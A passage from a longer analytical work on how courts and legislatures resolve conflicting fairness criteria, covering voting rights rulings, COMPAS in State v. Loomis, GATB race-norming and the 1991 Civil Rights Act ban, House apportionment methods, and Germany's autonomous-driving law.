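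The majority replied that challengers need to show only a strong inference of intent, not prove it, and that without the new test, losing parties could present partisan complaints as racial ones. The second concern is reasonable where race and party closely overlap. But in those places a state can nearly always give a partisan reason for its map, so Kagan seems right about the practical effect. Pamela Karlan also objects in Just Security that section 2 now merely restates the Constitution's ban on deliberate discrimination, although Congress added the word "results" in 1982 to go further. The majority's best textual answer is that the same amendment expressly denies any right to proportional representation.

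The effects of *Callais* spread quickly. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that the decision undid a victory for Black voters in Mississippi, whose case was due to lead to special elections for the state's supreme court under a fairer map. According to the Congressional Research Service, some legislatures had already removed majority-minority districts by mid-May, before that year's elections. *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (Wang, 2026) lists state voting rights acts among the few protections left.

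Congress cannot easily reverse this decision the way it reversed *Wards Cove*, because the majority based its reading on the limits of Congress's power. Congress could still pass race-neutral rules, such as requiring independent commissions to draw the maps. The majority's reasoning does not apply directly to private employers, because Congress can regulate them under its commerce power without relying on the Fifteenth Amendment. But it is still encouraging to anyone who wants to challenge disparate-impact law in general.

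### Which comparison shows harm?

Courts sometimes have to choose between statistical comparisons, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear such a case on 19 October 2026, about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the district began considering poverty at applicants' previous schools, and the share of places going to Asian American children fell. A group of parents sued in 2020. Under a later version of the policy, children qualify for a lottery through a standardized test, and those from richer schools, where Asian American children are concentrated, need higher scores.

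The parents argue that the district designed the policy to admit more black and Latino children at the expense of Asian Americans. The district calls it "a colorblind lottery". The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American children's share of the places was still larger than their share of the applicants.

Much depends on the comparison. Suppose 1,000 children, 300 of them Asian American, apply for 100 places. A new policy reduces the number of Asian American children admitted from 50 to 35.

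| Comparison | Result for Asian American children |
|---|---|
| Share of places against share of applicants | 35% against 30%, so no apparent harm |
| Chance of admission against other applicants | 11.7% against 9.3%, so no apparent harm |
| Places after the change against places before | 35 against 50, a fall of 30% |
| Children with the same test score | Those at richer schools may miss the lottery when others qualify |

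The top two rows are close to the equal selection rates behind the four-fifths rule. The bottom row is closer to the idea of treating people with the same score the same way. All four can be true of one policy.

Modan (2026) reports in *Supreme Court takes case on K-12 admissions policies* that the question for the justices is whether challengers must first show that the policy harmed a group's enrolment relative to its share of the applicants. The parents object that under such a rule a school district could "set specific racial targets, hit them", and avoid any inquiry into its motives. The objection is serious because a group can be overrepresented and still be the target of deliberate discrimination. But if any fall in a group's enrolment from an earlier level counts as harm, the old policy becomes the standard of fairness even if it was itself unfair.

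The appeals courts have disagreed about how to judge such policies. Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split* notes that the Supreme Court had turned away two similar cases in the previous three years. It is due to hear this one in the term that began in October 2026. A win for the parents could revive their lawsuit, but they would still have to prove that the district meant to discriminate. A win would also increase the legal risk for schools that change a neutral rule partly to reduce a racial gap.

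### Sex, accuracy and trade secrets

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, the risk tool from the Broward County dispute, in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the tool violated his right to due process, partly because it took account of sex and partly because its maker kept the method secret.

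Men reoffend more often than women with similar records. A tool that ignores sex will tend to overstate women's risk and understate men's, while a tool that uses it can give a man a worse score than a woman with the same history. The court accepted the use of sex because it made the scores more accurate, and it found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing. In effect, it gave calibration by sex priority over ignoring sex. But Loomis had not brought an equal-protection claim, which the state might have found harder to answer because American courts demand a very strong justification when a government treats men and women differently.

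The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether or how long to imprison someone. Reports containing the scores must carry warnings, including one that some studies had questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The ruling came two months after ProPublica's analysis, so the court could have considered whether error rates or predictive values should be equal. It left that question to individual judges, who are warned about possible bias but given no way to correct for it.

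The parties could not agree on how COMPAS used sex. The court accepted the secrecy, reasoning that Loomis could check his own answers to the questionnaire and challenge the resulting scores. The EU's highest court took a stricter view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit score. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but it also recognizes trade secrets. Austria had resolved the conflict in advance with a law that generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a business secret.

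The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Austria could not do this. The scoring company must explain, in terms the customer can understand, how it used the customer's data to reach the result. It does not have to publish its algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be a good explanation. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the score might be enough. If the company believes that even this would reveal a secret, it must give the material to a regulator or a court, which will weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy in that case.

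The rule that higher law wins settled part of this dispute, since EU law overrode the Austrian statute. But EU law itself protects both interests, so the judges replaced a fixed ranking with a case-by-case one. This is fairer to a customer whose request would reveal little, but it is less predictable and requires someone to examine the secret material each time.

### What a ruling can settle

Courts are good at deciding whether a particular reason or method is unlawful. They can also establish that a constraint was never as strict as people thought, which sometimes removes the conflict, as in *Callais*. Their reasons are public, both sides can argue, and the losing side can usually appeal. Few of these things were true of the choices in the Amsterdam or Upstart cases.

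Courts usually act late. New Haven and its firefighters waited about five years for a final answer, and Louisiana waited about four. In the meantime, Louisiana held one congressional election with a map that a federal judge had found probably illegal, and another with a map that the Supreme Court later struck down. Software changes faster than courts rule, as Upstart's monitor found, so a court might easily rule on a model that is no longer in use.

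A ruling may not even end the dispute that produced it. New Haven faced lawsuits from both sides over the same firefighter exams. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court suggested that the city could use the exam results without losing a disparate-impact case. Michael Briscoe, a black firefighter, then sued over the weight given to the written exam, and a federal appeals court held in 2011 that *Ricci* did not bar his suit.

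Judges seldom name a statistical measure because they answer the claims that the parties bring, which are about motive, justification or opportunity rather than false positive rates. They can set numbers when the quantity is simple and nobody disputes how to count it. American courts, for example, generally presume that population differences of less than 10 per cent between state legislative districts are acceptable. Choosing between error rates and predictive values, however, means deciding whose mistakes matter more, and a judge with one defendant in court is badly placed to decide that for everyone the tool will score.

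When a court strikes down a decision, it also tends to return the choice to whoever made it. After *Callais*, Louisiana's legislature could still decide how much weight to give compact districts, county lines and protecting incumbents.

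## What happened when Congress settled the conflict over an employment test?

In 1991, Congress banned a method that government job offices had used to make an aptitude test fairer to minority applicants. The same Act kept the disparate-impact rule that had led officials to adopt the method. By then, the US Employment Service, the Justice Department and a committee of scientists had all taken positions on how to score the test. Two decades earlier, researchers had worked out the problem behind this dispute.

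### What test researchers knew by 1976

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 led American researchers to ask how anyone could tell whether a test discriminates. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, describe several answers that are close or identical to today's fairness criteria:

- Cleary (1968) called a test biased if a single formula for predicting performance from scores is consistently too high or too low for one group. This is close to calibration within groups.
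- Thorndike (1971) wanted the number of people selected to bear the same ratio to the number who would succeed in each group, which is the measure Miconi calls harshness.
- Cole (1973) wanted people who would succeed to have the same chance of selection in each group. This means equal false negative rates.

In 1971, Darlington expressed several definitions in the same mathematical form, using correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities go together. Let a be the correlation between group membership and performance, and r the correlation between test scores and performance. Each definition then allows a different correlation between group membership and test scores.

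| Definition | Correlation it requires between group and score | If a = 0.2 and r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | a/r | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | a | 0.2 |
| Group affects scores only through performance | a × r | 0.1 |
| Group and score are unrelated | 0 | 0 |

The first three definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly (r = 1) or the groups perform equally well (a = 0). They disagree more when the test predicts less accurately. If r falls to 0.25, Cleary's definition requires a correlation of 0.8 between group and score, and the third requires 0.05. If r is lower than a, no test can satisfy Cleary's definition, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The formulas assume that the quantities follow a joint normal distribution.

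Thorndike's definition always lies between Cleary's and the third, but Darlington doubted that it would end the argument, since "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". He wanted policymakers to decide openly how much accuracy to trade for other goals. Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and that people should deal with them explicitly. That March, the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to the subject, including an article that considered equal error rates. Research on such definitions then largely stopped. In 2001, Cole called the results disappointing because nobody had found an agreed way to determine whether a test was fair.

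### Percentiles by race

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supports the state offices that refer job seekers to employers. In 1947, it began offering them the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which tests reasoning, perception and coordination. By 1980, the service believed the GATB could predict performance in almost any job and wanted the offices to use the test much more.

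The obstacle was a large racial gap in scores. On average, black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white ones, so a typical black applicant did better than only about 16 per cent of white applicants. The gap for Hispanic applicants was about half as large. According to Gottfredson (1994), in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, who opposed the policy, the service feared that employers would avoid a test that exposed them to disparate-impact lawsuits. In 1981 it therefore gave the states a new scoring system, later known as race-norming:

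1. The office combined each applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs.
2. It converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group, which was black, Hispanic or "other".
3. It referred applicants to employers in order of these percentiles.

In one job family, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 report on the test. Gottfredson reports that for many skilled jobs, the same raw score of 300 became 79 for a black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else.

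The system aimed at equal selection rates, but how close it came depended on the sample behind the conversion tables. The service had pooled workers from different jobs, which could exaggerate the gap between minority and majority scores. In an example from the 1989 report, minority applicants average 14 for one job and 17 for another, while majority applicants average 20 and 23. The gap is 6 points in each job, but more of the minority applicants want the lower-scoring job, so pooling all the scores makes the gap 7. Adding 7 points to every minority score then overcorrects in both jobs. When the report applied the real tables to workers in 72 jobs, with a cutoff that half the majority workers passed, 55 per cent of minority workers passed in the median job.

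Few people outside the system understood it. Employers did not receive the conversion tables, and applicants did not learn that the office had compared them only with their own group. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a magazine article hostile to the practice, describes a Virginia applicant named Holman whose handout explained that a score of 50 was better than those of 49 per cent of test takers nationwide. The 1989 report, which supported adjusting scores, also called this practice "deceptive".

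### The Justice Department objects

In November 1986, William Bradford Reynolds, head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, told the Employment Service that its scoring was illegal. According to *Issues in Equity and Law*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1989 report, Reynolds argued that the law allowed racial preferences "only as a last resort", to remedy serious discrimination by a particular employer. The Employment Service was giving them on behalf of every employer, whether or not that employer had ever discriminated.

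The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, read the cases differently. For example, in 1980 an appeals court had approved adding 250 points to each minority candidate's score on a promotion exam because there was evidence that the exam underpredicted their performance. But in 1987, one appeals court rejected San Francisco's reweighting of its police tests, and another rejected a plan to choose firefighters from separate lists by race and sex. The Supreme Court had never ruled on scoring within groups.

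Employers who wanted to use the test risked lawsuits either way, from minority applicants over the unequal results of raw scores or from white applicants over adjusted ones. The Employment Service had told some employers, or at least let them believe, that using its system protected them from such lawsuits, which was not true.

The two departments agreed that the service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had evaluated the test and its scoring. This gave scientists a dispute mostly about law and policy. The committee declined to decide whether the adjustments were legal, but it took a position on whether they were fair.

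### The carpenters

The committee illustrated the problem with data on 91 white and 45 black carpenters who had taken the test and whose supervisors had rated their work. It used arbitrary cutoffs to classify each carpenter as passing or failing the test and as doing the job well or poorly.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good worker, passed | 60 | 8 |
| Good worker, failed | 11 | 8 |
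| Poor worker, passed | 9 | 5 |
| Poor worker, failed | 11 | 24 |
| Share of those who passed who were poor workers | 13% | 38% |
| Share of those who failed who were good workers | 50% | 25% |
| Share of good workers who failed | 15% | 50% |
| Share of poor workers who passed | 45% | 17% |

A white carpenter could fairly complain that the test was too generous to black carpenters. A black carpenter who passed was almost three times as likely to be a poor worker as a white one who passed, and half the white carpenters who failed would have done the job well. But a good black carpenter could reply that the test failed half of the good black carpenters and only 15 per cent of the good white ones.

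In Broward County, COMPAS came close to meeting one side's criterion. The carpenters' test met neither side's, and the two complaints had opposite remedies. A higher pass mark for black carpenters would probably have brought the meaning of a pass closer to equal for both groups, but it would have failed even more good black workers. A lower pass mark would have failed fewer of them, but would probably have widened the difference in what a pass meant.

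The committee explained that such errors depend on scores, not on race itself. An imperfect test wrongly rejects many people with low scores, so a group with lower average scores has more of its good workers rejected. The committee concluded that a test can satisfy both criteria "only if prediction of job performance from test score is perfect", or if each combination of score and performance is as common in one group as in any other. These two conditions are close to the exceptions in the theorems published 27 years later, in 2016.

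Even specialists confused the two criteria. Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee examined data on 47 jobs and told the committee that tests "systematically under-predict black job performance". The committee replied that the data instead showed that good black workers failed the tests more often. Across 72 studies, a formula based on both groups was slightly more likely to overpredict black workers' performance than to underpredict it.

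The carpenter figures are a useful illustration but weak evidence. Only 13 black carpenters passed, so if supervisors had rated two of the five poor ones as good, the figure of 38 per cent would have been 23. The ratings might also have been biased, as the committee acknowledged. And the gap in performance between the two groups was unusually wide, with 78 per cent of the white carpenters but only 36 per cent of the black ones counted as good. If the gap in test scores and the correlation between scores and performance had been typical, about 68 per cent of the black carpenters would have counted as good.

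### How much to add to a score

The committee estimated the average correlation between GATB scores and job performance at 0.3. A test with that correlation is useful to an employer, but many of its predictions about individuals will be wrong. An applicant who scores better than only 16 per cent of people still has a 38 per cent chance of being an above-average worker.

It used this correlation to work out how much an imperfect test disadvantages good workers from a lower-scoring group. Suppose the average minority score is m below the majority average, the correlation between scores and performance is r in both groups, and the same formula predicts performance for everyone. We measure both scores and performance in standard deviations and set the majority averages at zero.

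1. The minority group's average score is −m, so its average performance is −rm.
2. Among majority workers who perform at level y, the average score is ry.
3. Among minority workers who perform at level y, the average score is −m + r(y + rm), which equals ry − (1 − r²)m.

So minority workers score (1 − r²)m lower than majority workers who do the job equally well. The committee's "performance-based" rule adds that amount to each minority score. With r = 0.3, it adds 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 of the gap, so a gap of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.09 standard deviations. If the test predicted job performance perfectly, the rule would add nothing.

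The Employment Service's percentiles removed the whole gap, so for this test the two rules gave nearly the same results. The committee compared both rules with raw scores, assuming a correlation of 0.2 within each group and a gap of 0.9 standard deviations.

| Rule | Minority applicants referred when 20% of majority applicants are | Correlation with performance across all applicants |
|---|---|---|
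| Raw scores | 4% | 0.22 |
| Percentiles within groups | 20% | 0.20 |
| Performance-based adjustment | 19% | 0.20 |

The loss of accuracy looks small, but it would be larger if the test overpredicted minority performance, as some of the data suggested. On that assumption, adjusting the scores within groups cut the correlation from 0.23 to 0.18. The difference also matters more to an employer with 20 candidates for each job than to one with three. The committee considered one race-neutral alternative, referring people at random from everyone above a minimum score, but this method reduced the correlation to 0.13 or less and still produced very unequal referral rates.

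The committee judged that the harm from using raw scores was "out of all proportion" to the gain in performance, and recommended that the service continue adjusting scores for black and Hispanic applicants. It slightly preferred the percentiles because they were simpler. In the National Academies' *Central Recommendations*, it also proposed giving employers both a percentile, with the comparison group named, and the chance that the applicant would be an above-average worker. If a black and a white applicant were both at the 50th percentile of their groups, their chances would be 40 and 50 per cent respectively.

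The committee also suggested that the service study a compromise, in which the office would refer anyone who qualified under either raw or adjusted scores. In its example, an employer with two vacancies asks to see four people. The top four by raw score are three white applicants and one black applicant, and the top four by adjusted score are one white applicant and three black applicants. The two lists together contain six people, and the office would refer all of them. Nobody would lose a referral, but the conflict would remain, because the employer would still have to choose two of the six. If the employer chose at random, someone on the raw-score list would have a one in three chance of a job instead of one in two. The committee liked the plan partly because it would make employers responsible for the composition of their workforce.

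### Was it a scientific conclusion?

Many personnel researchers reacted angrily. Gottfredson mainly accused the committee of turning a political decision about racial preferences into "a seemingly technical, scientific issue". The data showed two kinds of unfairness, one to each group, and there was no technical reason to correct one rather than the other. The committee acknowledged that most specialists judged tests by the accuracy of their predictions, at least as a minimum requirement.

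Gottfredson also simulated an adjustment that raised the black carpenters' scores by 1.05 standard deviations and left the white carpenters' scores unchanged.

| | Black carpenters, original scores | Black carpenters, adjusted scores | White carpenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed | 50% | 13% | 15% |
| Poor workers who passed | 17% | 59% | 45% |
| Share of those who passed who were poor workers | 38% | 55% | 13% |

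Six more good black workers passed, but so did 12 more poor ones. Most of the black carpenters who passed were now poor workers, so being black would, in Gottfredson's words, be "strongly associated with being a poor worker". This is a real drawback that the committee's correlations do not show. But the simulation probably makes it look larger than it usually would be, because these carpenters had such different rates of good work.

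Gottfredson went too far in claiming that treating good workers equally contradicts treating poor workers equally. The theorems show that a selection method can have equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates if its predictive values are allowed to differ. Adding the same amount to every black applicant's score doesn't guarantee that both error rates will be equal.

A harder objection to answer is that the committee's rule corrects a difference between group averages, so it can make good workers' chances more equal across groups without helping the particular people the test misjudged. The committee itself said that prediction errors hurt low scorers of every race. Yet every black and Hispanic applicant would receive the adjustment, including high scorers, and low-scoring white applicants would receive nothing. Because offices referred people from the top of the list down,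 minority applicants who already scored well would benefit first.

Critics also accused the committee of understating how well the test worked, which would make the adjustment look more necessary and its drawbacks smaller. They may have been right, but a higher estimate would have little effect on the size of the adjustment. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the committee's formula would add 75 per cent of the gap.

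The committee had been more open about its values than these critics acknowledged. It wrote that the issue could not be "settled by psychometric considerations alone", meaning by the science of testing. Its moral premise was that a test's errors should not fall most heavily on groups already burdened by discrimination. It also designed the plan with two lists to avoid taking referrals away from white applicants. But Gottfredson was right to criticize its claim that the unequal errors provided "scientific grounds" for adjusting scores. Researchers could measure how often good workers in each group failed the test, but they could not establish scientifically that this mattered more than what a pass meant to an employer.

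### How the ban passed

Congress was already fighting over job discrimination. In early 1990, supporters of civil rights groups introduced a bill to reverse several Supreme Court decisions, including *Wards Cove*. Clegg, a former Justice Department official, recounts in his history *Introduction* (1994) that President George H. W. Bush's administration attacked the legislation as a "quota bill". Bush vetoed it that October, and the Senate sustained the veto by one vote.

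According to Gottfredson, the committee's idea of fairness had entered the official legislative history of that bill, so judges might have read the law as requiring adjusted scores. Publicity about this embarrassed sponsors who were insisting that their bill had nothing to do with quotas. In 1991, Representative Henry Hyde proposed a ban on adjusting scores by race, sex, religion or ethnic origin. That June, the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* reported that the House Judiciary Committee had defeated his proposal. More than 30 states were adjusting scores at the time. The sponsors of the main bill later gave in and accepted a ban.

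The House passed a version of the bill in June by 273 votes to 158, which was 15 short of the number needed to override another veto (Los Angeles Times, *Democrat Rights Bill Passes House*, 1991). The two sides then agreed on a compromise that limited damages and left the courts to define a key legal term (Miller, *Senate Approves Bill Easing Job-Discrimination Lawsuits*, 1991). The Senate passed it by 93 votes to 5 on 30 October, and the House by 381 to 38 a week later (Voteview, *Key Vote 102nd Congress > House > Vote 372*, 1991). It became law on 21 November.

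Members of Congress were voting on a large package that also dealt with damages, harassment and the burden of proof, and hardly anyone in either party wanted to defend race-norming in public. These majorities therefore do not show that 93 senators had compared the fairness criteria and chosen one.

### What section 106 forbade and what it left open

Section 106 of the Act applies to employment tests used to select or refer applicants for jobs or promotions. It bars anyone covered by Title VII from changing people's scores, setting different pass marks or "otherwise alter[ing] the results" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ruled out the Employment Service's percentiles and the committee's performance-based rule. It almost certainly ruled out the two-list plan as well, because one list used adjusted scores.

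Congress banned adjusting scores or pass marks by group, whichever kind of fairness an employer is trying to achieve, so it did not choose the critics' criterion over the committee's. The ban has no exception for a test that predicts badly for one group. An employer that finds its test underpredicts women's performance may not add points to women's scores, even though this would make the predictions fairer by Cleary's definition. An employer also could not have raised the pass mark for black carpenters on the ground that the test overpredicted their performance.

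Employers still had to defend tests with very unequal results as a business necessity, but the Act left the courts to decide what that term meant. Instead of defining it, Congress referred to the concepts in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*, and those earlier decisions had worded the standard in several ways.

Section 106 also did not mention other ways to reduce the gap, such as banding, in which an employer treats scores as equal if the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Gottfredson calculated that a band on one common test could be 0.96 standard deviations wide, nearly the average gap between black and white test takers. An employer that then preferred minority applicants within the band could achieve much the same result as race-norming without changing any scores. Gottfredson thought banding was another political choice presented in technical language.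 Choosing at random within a band would avoid the racial preference but do much less to close the gap.

Another legal way to narrow the gap was to change the questions before anyone took the test. Illinois had done this with its licensing exams for insurance agents since 1985, after a lawsuit by the Golden Rule Insurance Company. Where possible, it used questions on which black and white candidates' success rates differed by no more than about 15 percentage points. The committee had rejected this approach for the GATB because it had reduced the gap only modestly in Illinois and could make a test less accurate.

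### What became of the test

The Labor Department had been losing confidence in the system before Congress acted. In 1990, Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole announced a two-year moratorium on the GATB to improve its predictions and make sure it was legally sound, but the moratorium had not taken effect by the following June. After the ban, the department stopped adjusting scores but kept the test. It still considered the GATB valid, though not as the only basis for referrals, and planned to spend $6 million studying how to improve it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

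Without adjustments, however, state offices again faced the risk that the Employment Service had tried to avoid in 1981. On the committee's assumptions, an office using raw scores would refer 4 per cent of minority applicants when it referred 20 per cent of majority ones, a ratio of 20 per cent, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 80 per cent. An office could defend the test as job-related, but doing so was expensive and the outcome was uncertain. Most states stopped using the GATB to refer people to jobs.

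They had complied with both rules by stopping the activity that made the rules conflict. But job seekers still needed referrals, and offices still had to choose whom to send. Later, when advising on the Labor Department's plans, a National Academies board doubted that small changes to the GATB could both improve its predictions and reduce its adverse impact. The board suggested looking at other evidence about applicants, such as biographical information, but warned that alternatives would be difficult and costly to develop.

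## When do legislatures and governments choose, and when do they leave it to others?

In 1991, Congress banned one way of scoring a test but did not choose between measures of fairness. It has been more decisive about a mathematical conflict that affects its own members.

### Dividing seats among the states

The US Constitution gives each state seats in the House of Representatives in proportion to its population, with a minimum of one. A state's exact share is rarely a whole number, so Congress needs a rule for rounding. Alexander Hamilton supported one such rule in 1792. It rounds every state's share down, then gives the remaining seats to the states with the largest fractions.

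In this invented example, three states share 10 seats at two successive censuses. Populations are in thousands.

| | First census | Exact share | Seats | Second census | Exact share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 145 | 1.45 | 2 | 147 | 1.47 | 1 |
| State B | 744 | 7.44 | 7 | 751 | 7.51 | 8 |
| State C | 111 | 1.11 | 1 | 102 | 1.02 | 1 |

A grew by 1.4 per cent between the censuses and B by 0.9 per cent, yet A lost a seat to B. Mathematicians call this the population paradox.

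Divisor methods avoid this paradox. They divide every state's population by the same number, round the results, and adjust that number until the seats add up to the right total. A state cannot lose a seat to one that grew more slowly. But a divisor method can break another sensible rule, that each state should get its exact share rounded either up or down. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Peyton Young showed in *Fair Representation* (1982) that, except in very small cases, no method can always follow this rule and avoid the paradox.

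Congress uses a divisor method called equal proportions, which rounds at the geometric mean of the two nearest whole numbers. A result between 1 and 2 rounds up once it passes √(1 × 2), or about 1.41. In the example, this gives A two seats at both censuses. The method can break the rounding rule. If 100 seats are divided among one state with an exact share of 92.65 and five states with 1.47 each, every small state gets two seats and the large one gets 90 instead of 92 or 93. But Balinski and Young estimated that equal proportions would break the rule in only about three of every 1,000 apportionments, so Congress gave up little in practice.

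After the 1920 census, Congress could not agree on a new apportionment, and the states kept their old seats for the rest of the decade. In 1929, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended the method of equal proportions because it minimizes the relative differences between states in people per seat. The main alternative was a divisor method that rounds at the halfway point. On the 1940 census figures, the two methods differed on a single seat. Equal proportions gave it to Arkansas, a safely Democratic state, while the alternative gave it to Michigan, which leaned Republican. Democrats controlled Congress, which adopted equal proportions in 1941 in a vote that followed party lines almost exactly, apart from Michigan's Democrats.

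The formula was chosen for partisan reasons, but it has applied ever since, whichever party it helped. Montana lost one of its two seats after the 1990 census and sued, asking for a method that would have taken a seat from Washington state instead.

| | Montana 1 seat, Washington 9 | Montana 2 seats, Washington 8 |
|---|---|---|
| People per seat in Montana | 803,655 | 401,828 |
| People per seat in Washington | 543,105 | 610,993 |
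| Difference | 260,550 | 209,165 |
| Difference as a share of the smaller figure | 48% | 52% |

Moving the seat would have made the states more equal in absolute terms but less equal in relative terms. In *Department of Commerce v. Montana* (1992), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the existing method, reasoning that the Constitution does not specify which kind of inequality to minimize and that Congress had made a reasonable choice in good faith after decades of study and debate.

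### Germany's rule for unavoidable crashes

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving allows cars without a human driver in approved areas and sets rules for manufacturers on what the cars must do when they cannot avoid causing harm. The system must consider how important the threatened interests are, and human life ranks highest. If every option endangers someone's life, the system may not weigh the people by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

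The ban on weighing people resembles the American ban on disparate treatment. A manufacturer can obey it fairly easily by leaving such characteristics out of the decision. But it doesn't guarantee equal results, because a car whose cameras detect children less reliably than adults could comply and still be more likely to hit a child.

The law leaves several harder choices open:

- **Numbers.** It does not say whether a car should hit one person to avoid hitting two. An official ethics commission had concluded in 2017 that programming cars to reduce injuries in general might be justifiable, but it rejected trading one victim's life against another's.
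- **Passengers and bystanders.** The law does not settle whether a car may put its passengers at greater risk to protect a pedestrian.
- **Small risks.** Suppose one manoeuvre has a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone and another is certain to break someone's leg. If life strictly comes first, the car must break the leg. But a car that took the ranking this literally could never leave the garage, since every trip carries some risk of death.

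Germany's legislature had a constitutional reason not to order self-driving cars to sacrifice one person to save two. In 2006, the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because the law treated the innocent passengers as mere objects. A rule for cars might have met a similar objection. Manufacturers still have to program how the cars respond, and the authority that approves the cars has to judge the result. The law therefore made the choice on which most Germans could probably agree and left the others to engineers and officials.

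### How majorities can pass rules that conflict

A legislature can also create a conflict that none of its members wanted. Suppose three members vote on three rules for the welfare office, one rule at a time. They all know that the office can obey any two of the rules but not all three. Each member votes against a different rule, so every rule passes two to one.

| | Spend at most 100 | Serve all 12 applicants | Pay each at least 10 |
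|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

Each member voted for a set of rules that could all be met, but the set that passed could not be. The same can happen with fairness criteria if the three proposals are calibration, equal error rates, and permission to use an imperfect tool on groups with different base rates. Any two of these are compatible but all three are not, and a majority could easily pass all three.

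Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When proposals are logically connected in certain ways, no voting procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent result if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats all voters equally, and decides each proposal by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposal.

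Members could avoid the contradiction, but each method has a drawback. They could vote on the proposals one at a time and reject any that conflicts with those already passed. The rule voted on last would then fail, so whoever sets the agenda would decide which rule gives way. They could instead require more than two-thirds of the votes for each rule. If all three rules passed, fewer than a third of the members would have opposed each one, so at least one member would have voted for all three, which no consistent member would do. The higher threshold therefore prevents the contradiction, but in the example no rule would pass.

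Real legislatures usually vote on whole bills, and a competent drafter will notice a contradiction in one. The example fits better when a legislature passes the conflicting rules at different times. For instance, each of the three laws behind the American debt ceiling dispute could win a majority even if hardly anyone thought the government could obey all three.

### Why legislators leave conflicts open

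Legislators often see a conflict and avoid it with vague wording. Victoria Nourse and Jane Schacter (2002) interviewed staff of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, who valued clear drafting. But some said they had left language unclear on purpose because a clearer bill would not have passed. Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman (2013) surveyed 137 congressional staff who work on legislation and heard similar explanations, along with more innocent ones such as lack of time and the complexity of the subject.

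In *Legislative Deferrals* (2003), a study of four American labour laws passed between 1898 and 1935, the political scientist George Lovell argues that members of Congress sometimes knew their wording would leave the main dispute to judges. For example, unions celebrated the Clayton Act of 1914 because they thought it protected them from antitrust suits. Employers read it differently, and in 1921 the Supreme Court largely agreed with them. Members who had voted for the Act could then blame the judges and tell unions that they had tried to help.

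The 1991 Civil Rights Act is a particularly clear example of a legislature leaving the choice to others. Congress did not define "business necessity" in the Act. Both sides had been filling the record with statements that supported their own reading, so Congress also barred courts from using anything as legislative history on the subject except one short memorandum, which did not define the term either.

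The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters tend to notice losses more than gains of the same size, so politicians who must impose a loss often prefer to let someone else decide. Choosing between error rates and predictive values imposes this kind of loss, because either choice gives one group an obvious complaint.

An experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) supports part of this explanation. One player could divide money fairly or unfairly among four people, or leave the decision to a second player, who would also gain from the unfair division. Someone who had lost out could then punish the others. When the second player chose the unfair division, that player received most of the punishment, even though the first could have chosen the fair one. Delegation therefore shifted blame, at least among people playing for small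 sums in a laboratory.

Avoiding blame cannot be the whole explanation, though. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran studied 257 major American laws for *Delegating Powers* (1999) and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the other party held the presidency. If legislators only wanted to escape blame, they would gladly leave decisions to a president from the other party. Legislators seem to care about the decision as well, and to delegate more readily to people they expect to agree with them. But the next election may bring in a government that disagrees, and it can change the effect of a vague law without changing the words.

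### Choosing what to enforce

A president cannot repeal a statute, but can influence which parts of it federal agencies enforce. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in MyChesCo's *FTC Rejects Disparate-Impact Claims Under Consumer Law*. According to the Justice Department, the order objected that such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. That objection overstates the law, at least in employment, where different outcomes alone are not enough to win a lawsuit.

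The EEOC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that on 4 June 2026 the agency issued a national enforcement plan that formally gave priority to cases of intentional discrimination. Five days later, the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion that the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutionally push employers towards decisions based on race.

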